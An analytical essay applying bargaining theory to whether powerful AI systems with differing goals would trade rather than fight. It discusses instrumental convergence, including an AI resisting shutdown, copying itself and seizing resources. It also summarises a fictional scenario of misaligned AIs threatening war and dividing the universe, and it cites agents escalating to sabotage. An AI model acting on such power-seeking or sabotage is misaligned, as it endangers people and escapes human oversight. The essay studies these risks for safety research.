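# Do complementary resource demands make conflict among powerful AIs less likely?

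## Why rational parties would fight at all, and why different wants might stop them

A multipolar AI world has several powerful AI systems, none of which can dictate to all the others. In a unipolar world, a single system has surpassed or disabled its rivals. In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively judge the multipolar world to be safer for people, because some of its systems may share human aims and because even a much weaker humanity could have some influence in a coalition. Their main reservation is that the systems might fight a prolonged war, with humanity possibly among the casualties.

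How much AI systems will fight depends partly on what they want. Here, saying that a system "wants" an outcome means only that it chooses actions that make the outcome more likely. Two parties have complementary demands when each cares most about resources the other cares least about. One hopeful argument is that AI systems with different goals will often have complementary demands, so they will do better by trading than by fighting.

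Suppose two AI systems of comparable strength, A and B, have different goals but could both use the same resource, such as a large stock of computing power. Either could attack the other for it, but an attack would use up energy and hardware, would probably destroy part of the resource, and might fail. If both systems can foresee this, why would they ever fight?

The LessWrong entry *Value handshakes* quotes an essay in which Scott Alexander imagines that humans build an AI that turns the universe into paperclips, aliens in Andromeda build one that turns it into thumbtacks, and the two AIs meet. If they fight, each risks destruction, and both would have to use resources for weapons instead of paperclips or thumbtacks. The winner might end up so weak that a third party destroys it, and the loser might do something desperate as it loses. Alexander adds that if both can also predict who would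 win, fighting the war is redundant.

The story assumes two parties of roughly equal power. This matters because, as Goldstein points out in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, conflict harms the stronger side less as the gap in power grows, so strategic models don't apply to humans who step on ant-hills. Between closer rivals, "conflict" can have a fairly strict meaning, namely fighting, sabotage or threats carried out that leave every party worse off than some available agreement would. Small cases already exist. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) cites an Anthropic study in which AI agents with incompatible goals escalated to sabotage.

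### The puzzle of costly wars

Political scientists have long asked why rational states go to war. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) posed the question in the form that writers on AI have since adopted. Wars are destructive, and the parties know beforehand that they will be, yet wars recur. Suppose a war ends with one side holding 70 per cent of a territory. Both sides would have been better off if they had agreed to that division at the outset and kept the soldiers and cities they lost.

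Several familiar explanations of war don't show why rational states would fight when they could settle. States live under anarchy, meaning that no authority stands over them to stop the use of force, but this doesn't explain why a state would choose war over a less destructive settlement. A leader who expects the gains from war to exceed the losses should still prefer to get those gains without fighting. Fearon makes a similar complaint about the idea that a declining power attacks a rising one out of fear. The rising power has every reason to offer concessions to avoid the attack, so an explanation has to show what prevents the deal.

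Fighting over a prize shrinks it, so both parties can do better by settling. The choice between settling and fighting is therefore positive-sum, which makes it puzzling that rational parties ever fight. This puzzle is easy to miss partly because dividing a fixed prize is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one party gains, the other loses.

### The bargaining model

A small model makes the point exact. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, sets it up as follows. The whole prize is worth 1. If A and B fight, A wins with probability p and B with probability 1 − p, the winner takes everything, and the fighting destroys a share d of the prize. The model measures each side's prospects by expected utility, which multiplies the value of every possible result by its probability and adds up the products. The loser gets nothing, so the sums are short:

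- A's war payoff is p(1 − d).
- B's war payoff is (1 − p)(1 − d).

A party's war payoff is what it expects to get from fighting, net of losses, and it accepts no agreement worth less. Let x be A's share in a peaceful division, which leaves 1 − x for B. A accepts if x is at least p(1 − d). B accepts if 1 − x is at least (1 − p)(1 − d), so x can be at most 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d). The shares between these two limits make up the bargaining range, the set of agreements that both parties prefer to fighting, though exactly at a limit one side is indifferent. Subtracting the lower limit from the upper leaves d, so the range is exactly as wide as the share of the prize that fighting would destroy.

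Suppose A would win a war with probability p = 0.6, and the war would destroy a fraction d = 0.2 of the resources. A then expects 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 from fighting, and B expects 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. Together they expect 0.80, which is 0.20 less than they could divide peacefully. Both sides therefore prefer any peaceful split that gives A between 0.48 and 0.68 to fighting.

Changing A's chance of victory shifts the range of possible agreements but not its width. If A wins nine times in ten and d stays at 0.2, A's share must lie between 0.72 and 0.92, so even a very weak B gets something. An agreement is also possible however unhappy A is with the present division. Suppose A expects 0.48 from war and B expects 0.32, but A holds only 0.30 today and so would rather fight than accept the status quo. B can hand over another 0.18, which matches A's war payoff and leaves B with 0.52. That is 0.20 more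 than B would expect from war, which is again d. B keeps the whole saving because, in Powell's version, it makes a single offer that A must take or leave. Under other bargaining rules, the two would share the saving. The model determines which agreements are possible, but not which one the parties will reach.

The width does depend on how much fighting would destroy. If a war between A and B would destroy only 5 per cent of the prize, A's share has to fall between 0.57 and 0.62. This may be realistic for AI systems, since some might disable a rival through its software and take over its hardware nearly intact. In this model, such a war would still not be rational, but the narrow range leaves very little room for error.

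### What the model takes for granted

Fearon lists three assumptions behind the result. First, there is some true probability that A would win, even if the parties estimate it differently. Second, the prize can be divided, so A can receive a share such as 0.55. Third, the parties are risk-neutral or risk-averse, meaning that each likes a sure half of the prize at least as much as an even chance of getting all or nothing.

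Fearon thinks the last assumption is safe for most heads of state, who generally want to keep their territory and their office. It is less obviously safe for AIs. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, describes an agent that values a happy brain by the square of its size. This agent would prefer a 50% chance of getting all the matter in reach to a guaranteed half, because half the matter yields only a quarter of the value. If A and B both value the prize this way, with p = 0.6 and d = 0.2 as before, the winner of a war gets 0.8 of the prize, which is worth 0.8² = 0.64 to it. A's expected payoff from war is then 0.6 × 0.64 = 0.384, so A needs a share of at least about 0.62 to do as well by settling. By the same reasoning, B needs about 0.51. These shares add up to 1.13, so no division of the prize can satisfy both.

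Powell answers that the parties could draw lots. A lottery that awards the undamaged prize to A with probability 0.6 and to B with probability 0.4 gives them the same odds as the war and destroys nothing, so both prefer it. Even gamblers therefore have some agreement they would prefer to fighting, though the loser of the draw might not respect the result. Tomasik thinks such gamblers are rare but advises caution about the possibility. Nobody has much evidence on what shape the values of powerful AI systems will take.

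### What complementary demands would have to add

The calculation does not depend on why A and B want the prize. They may have different goals, as the paperclip and thumbtack systems do, or the same selfish goal. As long as both want all of the same resources, they have a bargaining range of width d, so wanting the same thing does not mean they will fight. And if two systems with different wants live in peace, the cost of war may be the whole explanation. Complementary demands make conflict less likely only if they do something that the cost of fighting does not already do.

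Different wants might lower the stakes. In Fearon's own version of the model, two people bargain over $100. Either can force a fight that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so both gain from any split that gives each of them between $31 and $69. Fearon notes that costs in this model are relative to the prize, so two states with little to gain from beating each other face high costs in the relevant sense, even if neither expects much damage. If the prize falls to $50 and the cost stays at $20, fighting is worth only $5 to each, and the acceptable splits cover 80 per cent of the prize instead of 40. If the prize is below $40, a fight loses money on average, and neither person would start one even if the alternative were getting nothing. If A has little use for what B holds, A is in a similar position to someone fighting over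 a small prize.

Complementary demands might also allow a compromise to create value that peacefully dividing a single prize could not. Tomasik imagines a future in which deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, compete for control with animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering in them. Each side has an even chance of winning and scores victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so it expects 50 from the struggle. The welfarists propose removing 60 per cent of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that the larger animals don't need, while keeping some of everything to preserve diversity. Tomasik guesses that each side might score this compromise at 60.

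The struggle in Tomasik's example destroys nothing. In Powell's model, a d of zero would shrink the bargaining range to a single point, and neither side would gain by settling. Here, both sides still gain 10 from compromise, entirely because they rank the animals differently. If the struggle also destroyed a fifth of the value at stake, each side would expect 40 from it, and compromise would be better by 20. The gain from avoiding destruction adds to the gain from differing wants. Tomasik stipulated the 60 that each side gets from compromise. He expects gains of this sort whenever two sets of values are not polar opposites, but how large they would be between actual AI systems is an open question.

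Even when a small gain already makes peace the better choice for both parties, a larger one matters because they may misjudge their chances of winning. Suppose A believes it would win 60 per cent of the time, while B puts A's chances at 50 per cent. With d = 0.05, A insists on 0.57 and B on 0.475, which together exceed what there is to share. With d = 0.2, the same disagreement leaves them demanding 0.48 and 0.40, with 0.12 left to bargain over. A wider range therefore leaves room for agreement despite errors that would eliminate a narrower one. If gains from trade also widen the range, they should provide some of the same protection against error, which is probably the best reason to think that complementary demands could reduce conflict as well as make peace more valuable.

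### Why agreement can still fail

Parties can fail to reach a deal within the bargaining range because each has private information about its own strength, wants or what it would lose by fighting. They can also fail because the prize is indivisible, meaning it loses most of its worth if they share it. In a commitment problem, all of them prefer an agreement to fighting, but at least one would later have reason to break it. In miscoordination, each commits itself to demands that turn out to be incompatible.

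Fearon proposed private information, commitment problems and, with less conviction, indivisibility as causes of conflict between rational parties. Powell treats indivisibility as a commitment problem, based on the lottery argument above. Miscoordination comes from work on AI. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) examine when it would be worth trying to prevent conflict between AI systems at or above human level in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*. In the same series, Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* lists causes of conflict between agents that maximise expected utility. The list is meant to be complete apart from a few implausible edge cases. In one, the parties settle into a bad pattern of play when a better one was possible. In another, a party refuses to cooperate because it suspects that its opponent punishes cooperators.

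The standing of miscoordination is a point of real disagreement. Powell mentions in a footnote, crediting a suggestion of Fearon's, that rational parties might fight simply because they have landed in the worse of two stable outcomes. He thinks this a weak explanation unless someone can show why they would land there. Clifton's central example works differently. Two agents each bind themselves in advance to a minimum demand, uncertain what the other has bound itself to, and the demands prove incompatible. Each may have made the best choice it could on what it knew. An ability to make binding promises, which would cure a commitment problem, does not cure this one and may make it worse. (The term has another use: *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a taxonomy of how groups of AI systems go wrong, reserves "miscoordination" for agents that share a goal and files every failure between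 agents with different goals under "conflict".)

Clifton also considers agents for which fighting is no loss. A purely spiteful agent wants its rival to do badly, and an unforgiving one would rather punish its rival forever than accept a settlement it dislikes. Pure cases seem unlikely to him, but milder versions of these preferences would still shrink the range of outcomes that the parties prefer to conflict. This matters for any argument that different wants prevent conflict, because one thing B might want that A doesn't is A's loss.

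### The optimistic argument in four premises

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, illustrates how different wants might prevent conflict. Two AI systems with goals alien to humanity, Agent-4 and Deep-2, have built up enough weaponry to threaten a catastrophic war. Elara-3, which serves the United States, opposes them. Agent-4 and Deep-2 care little for Earth, so they offer to leave it to Elara-3 in exchange for a division of the rest of the universe. The three agree that Deep-2 will get half of space and Agent-4 and Elara-3 a quarter each. They design another AI to enforce the agreement.

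The demands in this settlement are complementary only in part. Earth goes cheaply to the party that values it, but all three want space, and over space they haggle much as A and B do over their single prize. The haggling goes badly for Elara-3, which would probably have won a war and yet comes away with a quarter. It dreads the death and destruction a war would bring and dislikes gambling. Both traits lower its war payoff, which widens the bargaining range at Elara-3's expense, and its rivals press their advantage. The scenario is fiction and proves nothing about how likely such a deal is. It does give a fair picture of what the optimist has in mind, which comes to four premises:

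1. AIs with different goals will demand different resources.
2. Different demands create gains from trade, meaning that the parties gain by exchanging, compared with each keeping what it holds.
3. Those gains make agreement worth more than taking.
4. The parties can find such agreements and keep them.

Each of these is open to doubt. The first may fail because of instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with different final goals to seek the same means, such as energy, computing power and security. The third is weakest when one party expects to win easily, since it might then seize what it wants and keep what it would have traded for it. All the causes of failure on Clifton's list are reasons to doubt the fourth. Goldstein applied the bargaining model to a possible war between AI systems and humanity and concluded, on similar grounds, that the model gives no strong reason to expect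 peace.

The fourth premise also matters more than its place in the list suggests. In the one-prize model, an agreement better than fighting exists even without the first three premises, but rational parties sometimes fight because they cannot find it or cannot trust it. Complementary demands could make such an agreement more valuable without making it any easier to find or trust. The following sections test the premises in turn, beginning with what makes two demands complementary.

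## What makes two demands complementary

Tomasik's ecologists and animal welfarists gain from compromise because they rank the animals differently, but he had to guess how much they gain. A simpler example makes it possible to calculate. Suppose the world contains one unit of a resource X and one unit of a resource Y, and two AI systems value what they own as follows, where x and y are the amounts each has:

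- A's utility is 0.9x + 0.1y.
- B's utility is 0.1x + 0.9y.

A and B each value owning everything at 1. If A values having X alone at 0.9, A likes it as much as a 90 per cent chance of having everything and a 10 per cent chance of having nothing. The demands are complementary because A mostly wants X and B mostly wants Y.

As in the one-prize model, the winner of a war takes everything, and the fighting destroys a share d of it. With d = 0.2 and an even chance of victory, war is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to each side.

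| Outcome | Worth to A | Worth to B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Half of each resource to each | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| X to A, Y to B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

Dividing the resources by preference is therefore worth 1.0 more to A and B combined than war. If they had identical tastes, every complete division would be worth 1.0 in total, only 0.2 more than war. More generally, if each party gives its favourite resource a weight of w and the other resource 1 − w, the surplus over war is (2w − 1) + d, where 2w − 1 comes from the difference in their wants and d is what they save by not fighting. The difference in wants accounts for 0.8 of the 1.0 surplus when w is 0.9, but would add only 0.2 if w were 0.6.

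These sums depend on the convention that owning everything is worth 1 to each party. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, noted that multiplying all of a person's utilities by the same positive number does not change the preferences they represent. If owning everything were worth 2 to B instead, the surplus would be 1.5, though neither party's preferences would have changed. So the comparison between 1.0 and 0.2 is meaningful only because both cases use the same convention, but each party would prefer the outcome worth 0.9 here to the one worth 0.4 on any scale.

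Tomasik points out that, for a risk-neutral party, a chance p of winning everything is worth the same as owning a share p of everything. After the losses from fighting, A's even chance in a war is therefore like owning 40 per cent of X and 40 per cent of Y. This makes war a bad deal for A, which has little use for Y.

Even a much stronger A would rather have X alone than fight for both. If A has a 90 per cent chance of winning, war is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 to it, and X alone is worth 0.9. A would not fight for Y even if it were certain to win, because it would lose 0.18 from the damage to X and gain only 0.08 from the surviving part of Y. But this depends on how destructive the war is. If fighting destroyed only 5 per cent of the resources, A would prefer war to X alone once its chance of victory passed about 95 per cent.

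Complementarity comes in degrees. Suppose B's utility were 0.6x + 0.4y, so that both systems cared most about X. They could still trade, because A values X nine times as highly as Y and B values it only one and a half times as highly. If both start with half of each resource, A can trade its half of Y for a quarter of the world's X. This raises A's utility from 0.5 to 0.675 and B's from 0.5 to 0.55. Gains from trade require only that the two parties value the resources in different ratios, but complementary demands make those gains large.

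The amount of trade also depends on who holds what at the start. If A holds Y and B holds X, each starts with a value of only 0.1, and a swap raises both to 0.9. If A holds X and B holds Y, they have nothing to exchange, and A could gain at most 0.1 by capturing everything B owns. Systems with complementary demands may therefore trade heavily or leave each other alone.

### Complementary goods, comparative advantage and hybrid goods

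Complementary demands are easy to confuse with complementary goods, which are useful only together, such as AI chips and electricity. Suppose A and B both need chips and power in equal parts, so that each one's utility is the smaller of its two amounts. A system with 60 per cent of the chips and 60 per cent of the power has a utility of 0.6, and its rival has 0.4. Chips and power then behave like a single resource to be divided, and the surplus over war is back to 0.2.

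Trade may still be useful in such a world. If A owns all the chips and B owns all the power, neither can do anything, and swapping half for half gives each 0.5. But conquest is also attractive, because capturing B's power would let A use all its chips and get everything it wants. It is therefore not evidence of complementary demands that one AI system is short of electricity and another is short of chips.

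Comparative advantage is about production rather than wants. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* discusses Ricardo's law, under which even a country that is more productive in every way gains by trading with a less productive one. Two AI systems with identical wants could trade for that reason. Complementary demands depend on what the systems want, so they could exist even between systems that were equally good at producing everything.

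A hybrid good satisfies two sets of values with the same resource, so the parties need not divide it. Moorhouse and MacAskill's essay on trade between moral views, *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025), calls views "resource-compatible" if the same resources can almost fully satisfy them. If one group cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom, they might agree to create a society of blissful and wise beings. Tomasik's example of a hybrid good is a staple with room for a paperclip inside it.

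A weaker system can also bargain for a larger share of resources if it can help its rival while giving up little itself. Suppose a system that wants paperclips has twice the power of one that wants staples, so that dividing resources by power would give it two thirds. The staple-maker can offer to put paperclips inside its staples in exchange for more than a third. Both would then be better off than under the division by power.

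Two parties can gain fairly little from hybrid goods if their values are linear, meaning that twice the resources are always worth twice as much. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* gives the example of a lover of freedom and a lover of pleasure who own a galaxy each. Even if they found a design that was almost perfect by both standards and used it in both galaxies, each would only double what it had. A hundredfold gain would require one design that was nearly ideal for a hundred different value systems. In the two-resource example, each party can also do no better than double its value, since an even split is worth 0.5 and the maximum is 1.

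Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that linear views would often get close to that ceiling. If the best use of matter is very specific on each view, a mixture of the two uses will probably be poor on both. Views that look similar may even have less to trade than views that look different. For example, Annie and Bob both care about worship but disagree about which deity to worship, and no activity counts as worshipping both. Claudia cares mostly about the environment, so either of them could probably gain more from a deal with her than with each other. Similarly, two AI systems that want nearly the same thing, but disagree on one detail of how to make it, may have less to offer each other than two with unrelated goals.

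Shared wants can produce much larger gains when there are many parties. Forethought imagines a million people who each own a galaxy. Each values simulations of itself a thousand times as much as some good that everyone likes a little. If they all use their galaxies for the shared good instead, each gets a million times as much of something worth a thousandth as much, which is a thousandfold gain. With only three powerful AI systems, each would have to value the shared good at least a third as much as its private one to avoid losing from the switch, and each would still be tempted to let the other two provide it.

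### Where differences in wants could come from

*Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs*, which is about deals between humans and AI systems, starts from a case in which humans and AIs each form one coalition and both value resources linearly, without caring when they get them. It concludes that this game would be zero-sum, with no room for trade. That holds only if all resources are in effect one resource. A and B in the two-resource example also have linear values, and trade can take them from 0.5 to 0.9. Moorhouse and MacAskill give four reasons why groups might still want different things even with very advanced technology.

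The groups may want different kinds of resources. Some might want rocky planets to live on, while others want to preserve beautiful regions of space. In Tomasik's example, one AI wants to make paperclips and needs planets with iron and carbon for steel, while another wants to simulate flourishing minds and needs stars to power its computers. Each can give up what the other wants. It is less certain how sharply their needs would differ, because making steel also takes energy.

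Location can also matter. Moorhouse and MacAskill suppose that most people want a pleasant common-sense utopia and a smaller group wants as much total wellbeing as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies within reach, and both would get almost everything they wanted. An AI system might care about a much smaller place. *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* mentions systems that want their original data centre to run undisturbed and log high rewards for ever. A rival that wanted computing power in general could leave that building alone and lose very little.

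Some systems may be in more of a hurry than others. The same notes suggest that an AI might value getting reward or flexible computing power soon. Let X be computing power this year and Y computing power ten years from now. An impatient system would gladly sell its claim on Y for more of X, and a patient one would gladly buy it. The notes add that AIs that mainly care about the short term pose less of a takeover risk anyway, so some of these trades would take place where serious conflict was already unlikely. (Unequal patience can also be a cause of war.)

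Attitudes to risk may differ too. Even a very advanced civilisation might not know whether aliens have already settled a distant galaxy. A cautious system could trade its claim to that galaxy for guaranteed resources nearby. Partly for this reason, Forethought expects that parties with diminishing returns would trade away most of their resources to parties with linear values. Developers may have some influence over AIs' attitudes to risk. MacAskill argues in an interview with podcast host Robert Wiblin that training AIs to be risk-averse could greatly reduce the risk of a takeover.

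Different attitudes to risk can leave more room for a bargain, even if both parties want the same resource. Suppose A values its share of a prize at the square root of that share, so each extra bit matters less to it, while B's values are linear. With an even chance of winning and d = 0.2, A's expected value from war is about 0.45, so it would settle for a guaranteed fifth of the prize. B needs at least 0.4 of the prize. That leaves 0.4 to bargain over, twice as much as when both are risk-neutral. Tomasik compares the benefit to insurance. Someone who wants a single immortal copy of herself gains a great deal from a compromise that guarantees it, since her chance of winning control of everything may be tiny.

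### Trading with someone whose values differ

People can also trade actions. *Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) describes trades made possible by differences in moral views. In its main example, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares about animals, and her friend Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty. Paul does not think that animals matter morally, but he would find it only slightly inconvenient to give up meat. Victoria cares somewhat about poverty, though not enough to give 1 per cent of her income. They agree that he will stop eating meat if she donates that 1 per cent. This roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering and lets him direct several hundred dollars a year to the poor. Both gain by their own standards because each makes a small sacrifice for something the other values more.

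AI systems could make the same kind of deal about how they carry out their plans. Tomasik imagines that many factions want to run learning programs containing processes that suffer. A faction that wanted above all to prevent suffering could give the others stars and planets in exchange for using programs that don't suffer but need slightly more resources. That faction would keep less territory but get more of what it cared about.

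Ord's other main case is closer to an arms race. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a group that opposes gun control, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a group that supports it. Their gifts would mostly cancel out, so they agree to send the whole $2,000 to Oxfam, a development charity they both like, while remaining completely opposed on gun control. The deal can work even if both are somewhat overconfident about their own side. If each thinks their own side uses money twice as well as the other, each values the two original donations together as much as a single $500 gift to their own campaign. Both then prefer sending $2,000 to Oxfam as long as each thinks a dollar there does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar given to their own campaign. Two hostile AI systems might likewise spend less on opposing each other, provided they had some other use for the resources.

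Such trades face a problem of trust. Victoria can check whether Paul eats meat, but she also needs to believe that he would have kept eating it without the deal. Ord calls this counterfactual trust, and he thinks it is one reason the gains from moral trade are unlikely to match those from ordinary trade. A person might also start doing something objectionable so that others will pay him to stop. There are few real examples so far. Before the 2012 US presidential election, a website called Repledge offered to cancel out donations to the two main parties and send the money to charity, but it closed before making any trades, presumably because of unresolved legal questions.

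### How power changes the terms

The Nash bargaining solution is the best-known answer to which agreement the parties will reach. It is the agreement with the largest product of the two parties' gains, where each party's gain is how much better it does than it would with no agreement. Nash derived this rule from a few conditions: the parties don't settle on one agreement if another would be better for both, parties in identical positions get equal gains, and removing options they would not have chosen doesn't change the outcome.

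Nash's own example is a barter between Bill and Jack, who have nine objects between them. Jack's pen is worth 10 to Bill and 1 to Jack, and Bill's book is worth 2 to Bill and 4 to Jack. In the solution, Bill trades his book, whip, ball and bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so the product of their gains is 60. Bill gives up the ball even though he values it at 2 and Jack values it at only 1. If he kept it, their gains would be 14 and 4, and the product would fall to 56. The ball helps compensate Jack, because most of the gain from trading the other goods goes to Bill.

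Nash assumed that both parties know each other's preferences fully and that neither can affect the other without its consent. If Bill and Jack fail to agree, they keep their own things. Tomasik replaces this peaceful outcome with the expected result of a fight, so each side's power affects the bargain. For illustration, he assumes that if the animal welfarists score W out of 100, the ecologists can score at most 100 − W²/100. If the two sides are equally strong, the Nash solution gives the welfarists about 61 and the ecologists about 63. If the ecologists have an 80 per cent chance of winning, it gives the welfarists about 34 and the ecologists about 88. The welfarists then score much less than they would if the sides were equal, but still well above the 20 they would expect from a fight.

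Tomasik also points out that many other agreements would be stable. Once the ecologists commit to a demand that leaves the welfarists with more than 20, the welfarists can only accept it or ruin the deal, and the same is true with the roles reversed. Nash's rule identifies one reasonable agreement, but nothing forces two AI systems to reach it.

In the two-resource example, power matters less under Nash's rule when demands are complementary. If A and B have identical tastes and A's chance of victory rises from 50 to 90 per cent, A's share of the total rises from 0.5 to 0.82. With complementary demands, the same change in power leaves the solution where it was. A still gets X and B still gets Y, for a payoff of 0.9 each. Giving A more would mean taking some of Y from B, who would lose nine times as much value as A gained.

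That protection for the weaker party depends on the bargaining rule. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, showed that a different set of four conditions also leads to a unique solution, which differs from Nash's. Under their rule, each party gets the same fraction of the largest gain it could have had without driving the other to fight. If A had a 90 per cent chance of victory, it would get X and about a fifth of Y, leaving B with 0.70. If A could instead make a single offer that B had to take or leave, it could demand X and 91 per cent of Y, leaving B with 0.08, the same as B would expect from war.

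## Do different goals lead to different demands?

In the two-resource example, A wanted mostly X and B wanted mostly Y by assumption. The optimist's first premise is that real AI systems with different goals will often want mostly different resources too. But a system's demands depend on what it needs to achieve its goals as well as on the goals themselves, and systems with very different goals may need the same things.

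### What almost every goal requires

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, considers a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It can't play if someone turns it off, so it has a reason to resist. It also has reasons to copy itself onto other machines and to steal resources. Omohundro argues that AIs will want more space, time, free energy and matter because these help with almost any goal, and that they won't particularly care whom they hurt to get them.

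In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) named this idea instrumental convergence and extended it to AIs with apparently modest goals. An AI that cared only about its home planet could still use resources from elsewhere to build defences for the planet and computers to work out how best to use it. Even an AI whose only goal was to make 32 paperclips could keep using resources to check that it had made 32.

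Different goals can therefore produce the same demands. The paperclip and thumbtack systems in Alexander's story make different products, but both products are steel. Each system could use all the iron and energy within reach, and neither has anything to spare.

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) turned the argument into a mathematical model. Their model universe consists of separate regions, and at every step an agent chooses an action in each one. Some actions need resources, some use them up and some produce more. The agent assigns a value to each region's final state and chooses the plan with the highest total.

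What will it do in a region it is indifferent to, meaning that every state of that region has the same value for it? Suppose the region offers a "cheap lunch", a series of actions that yields new resources and pays back whatever it uses along the way. Building solar panels might be one. The argument then has three steps:

1. If the agent can start the cheap lunch with resources that its best plan leaves idle, it loses nothing by doing so. At least one of its best plans therefore exploits the region.
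2. If the new resources allow a better result elsewhere than the agent could get without them, any plan that leaves the region alone has a lower total. Every best plan therefore exploits the region.
3. Suppose the agent does care about the region, but the difference between its best and worst states is worth at most Δu. If the new resources add more than Δu elsewhere, every best plan still exploits the region.

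Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy universe in which each region is a row of bits. An agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or use one unit of energy to change a zero to a one. It wants as many ones as possible in the regions it cares about. If those regions have enough zeros to change, it will burn all but perhaps one of the bits in a region it doesn't care about.

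Suppose we add a second agent to the example, so that A wants ones in the first region and B wants ones in the second. Each region starts with 50 zeros and 50 ones. Their final goals are compatible. If each keeps to its own region, it can burn 25 zeros to turn the other 25 into ones, ending with 75 ones. But if A burns 50 bits in B's region, it can change all of its own zeros and end with 100 ones, leaving B with 50 at most. Compared with keeping to their own regions, A gains 25 ones and B loses at least 25, so they compete for energy even though neither cares what is in the other's region.

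The theorems concern a single agent, and they cover rivals only if that agent can predict the results of its actions in the rivals' regions. If B would defend its region, exploiting it might use up more of A's resources than it yields. The region would then not be a "cheap lunch", and the theorems would not apply. Bostrom likewise warned that other powerful agents complicate the reasons for acquiring resources in ways that nobody fully understood. Instrumental convergence gives A a reason to want B's resources, but whether A should try to take them depends on how much it would lose in doing so.

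Philosophers have also questioned how much the idea predicts. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concludes that the claim that power is useful for most goals has some truth but may have limited predictive use. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) cites another objection, that agents with different goals may also pursue different intermediate strategies. For example, a system preserving a forest and one searching for prime numbers both need some energy, but the first has much less use for computer chips.

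### How easily one resource turns into another

Shared needs undermine complementary demands more when AIs can easily turn one resource into another. Suppose there is one unit each of resources X and Y. A's goal requires only X and B's requires only Y, but each AI can convert a unit of the resource it doesn't need into c units of the one it does. If A owned everything, it could have 1 + c units of X. Owning only the original unit of X is therefore worth 1/(1 + c) as much to A as owning everything.

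If c is one ninth, X alone is worth 0.9, as in the original example, and the difference in what A and B want adds 0.8 to the surplus over war. If c is one half, X alone is worth 0.67 and the difference adds only 0.33. If c is 0.9, the difference adds about 0.05. When conversion is perfect, X and Y are in effect a single resource, so A and B have identical demands despite their different goals.

Bostrom argues that with mature technology, an AI could easily convert time, space, matter and free energy into whatever serves almost any goal. If so, demands that are complementary today may become less so as technology improves. For example, one system might now need chips while another needs factory robots, but both could later want the raw materials and energy to build whatever they like. Differences over location should last longer, because no technology can turn a distant galaxy into the particular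 planet or data centre that an AI cares about.

On the most pessimistic view, all AIs that want to maximise something are in zero-sum conflict with one another. A paperclip maximiser and a pencil maximiser must compete because only one of them can fill the universe with its product. The same is true of two systems that want metal paperclips and plastic ones. If a developer updated a system's goal from blue paperclips to red ones, even the old version would have a reason to destroy the new one before it became too strong. On this view, more variety in goals would only create more enemies.

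This may fairly describe what such systems would demand, but it doesn't follow that they must fight to the death. If a system's values are linear, it values half a universe of paperclips half as much as a whole one. Like A and B in the one-prize model, two such systems would both prefer some peaceful division to a destructive war. The battle royale follows only if they can't find such a division or can't rely on each other to keep it. The view is therefore a better objection to the claim that different goals create gains from trade than to the claim that peace is possible.

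### Values that a small share can satisfy

An AI might have satiable values rather than linear ones, which means that a limited amount of resources would nearly satisfy it. Suppose 1 per cent of the world's resources would give A 99 per cent of the value it could ever get. A could then gain at most another 1 per cent of that value by taking the rest of the resources, so it wouldn't accept even a 2 per cent risk of losing its own share in the attempt. If B has linear values, the two have complementary demands in practice, because A can leave nearly everything to B.

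The AI that wants 32 paperclips is a weaker counterexample than it seems. Bostrom says that it could pursue unlimited resources if doing so had no relevant downside. In a multipolar world, taking resources from a rival does have a downside, and the AI would gain very little from checking the same paperclips a fourth or fifth time. Security is a harder problem, because an AI that can keep its 1 per cent safe only by controlling much of the rest will still make large demands, even if its final goals require little.

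In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler (2024) argues that rapid growth can weaken the motive for conflict even when everyone wants the same resources. He assumes logarithmic utility, meaning that each doubling of an actor's resources is worth the same to it. An actor that expects total resources to grow a thousandfold would then gain much from any reasonable share, and relatively little more from a very large one.

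Suppose A and B each hold half of the world's resources and could make the total grow by cooperating. A can either accept half of the new total or try to get 90 per cent of it. If the attempt fails, there is no growth and A keeps what it has now. The table shows how much utility A gains from each share if its utility is the natural logarithm of its resources, and the probability of success above which A prefers to try for 90 per cent. The last column shows what that probability would be if A's utility were linear in resources.

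| Growth in total resources | Gain from 50% | Gain from 90% | Chance of success needed | Chance needed with linear values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.59 | Any | Any |
| By half | 0.41 | 0.99 | 41% | 29% |
| Thousandfold | 6.91 | 7.50 | 92% | 56% |

With thousandfold growth, A gets 92 per cent as much utility from half of the total as from 90 per cent of it. Trying to take the larger share would therefore be worthwhile only if A were at least 92 per cent sure of succeeding.

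The difference between the two gains is 0.59 in every row, so if A were certain of success, it would try for 90 per cent however much the total had grown. Drexler acknowledges a related problem in a footnote. Logarithmic utility makes a rise from $100,000 to $200,000 a year worth the same as a rise from $100 million to $200 million, but most people on $100,000 would be far more eager for the first. He therefore relies on people judging a large future gain from their current position. The thresholds in the table don't need that assumption, because the risk of missing out on the growth is enough to deter A.

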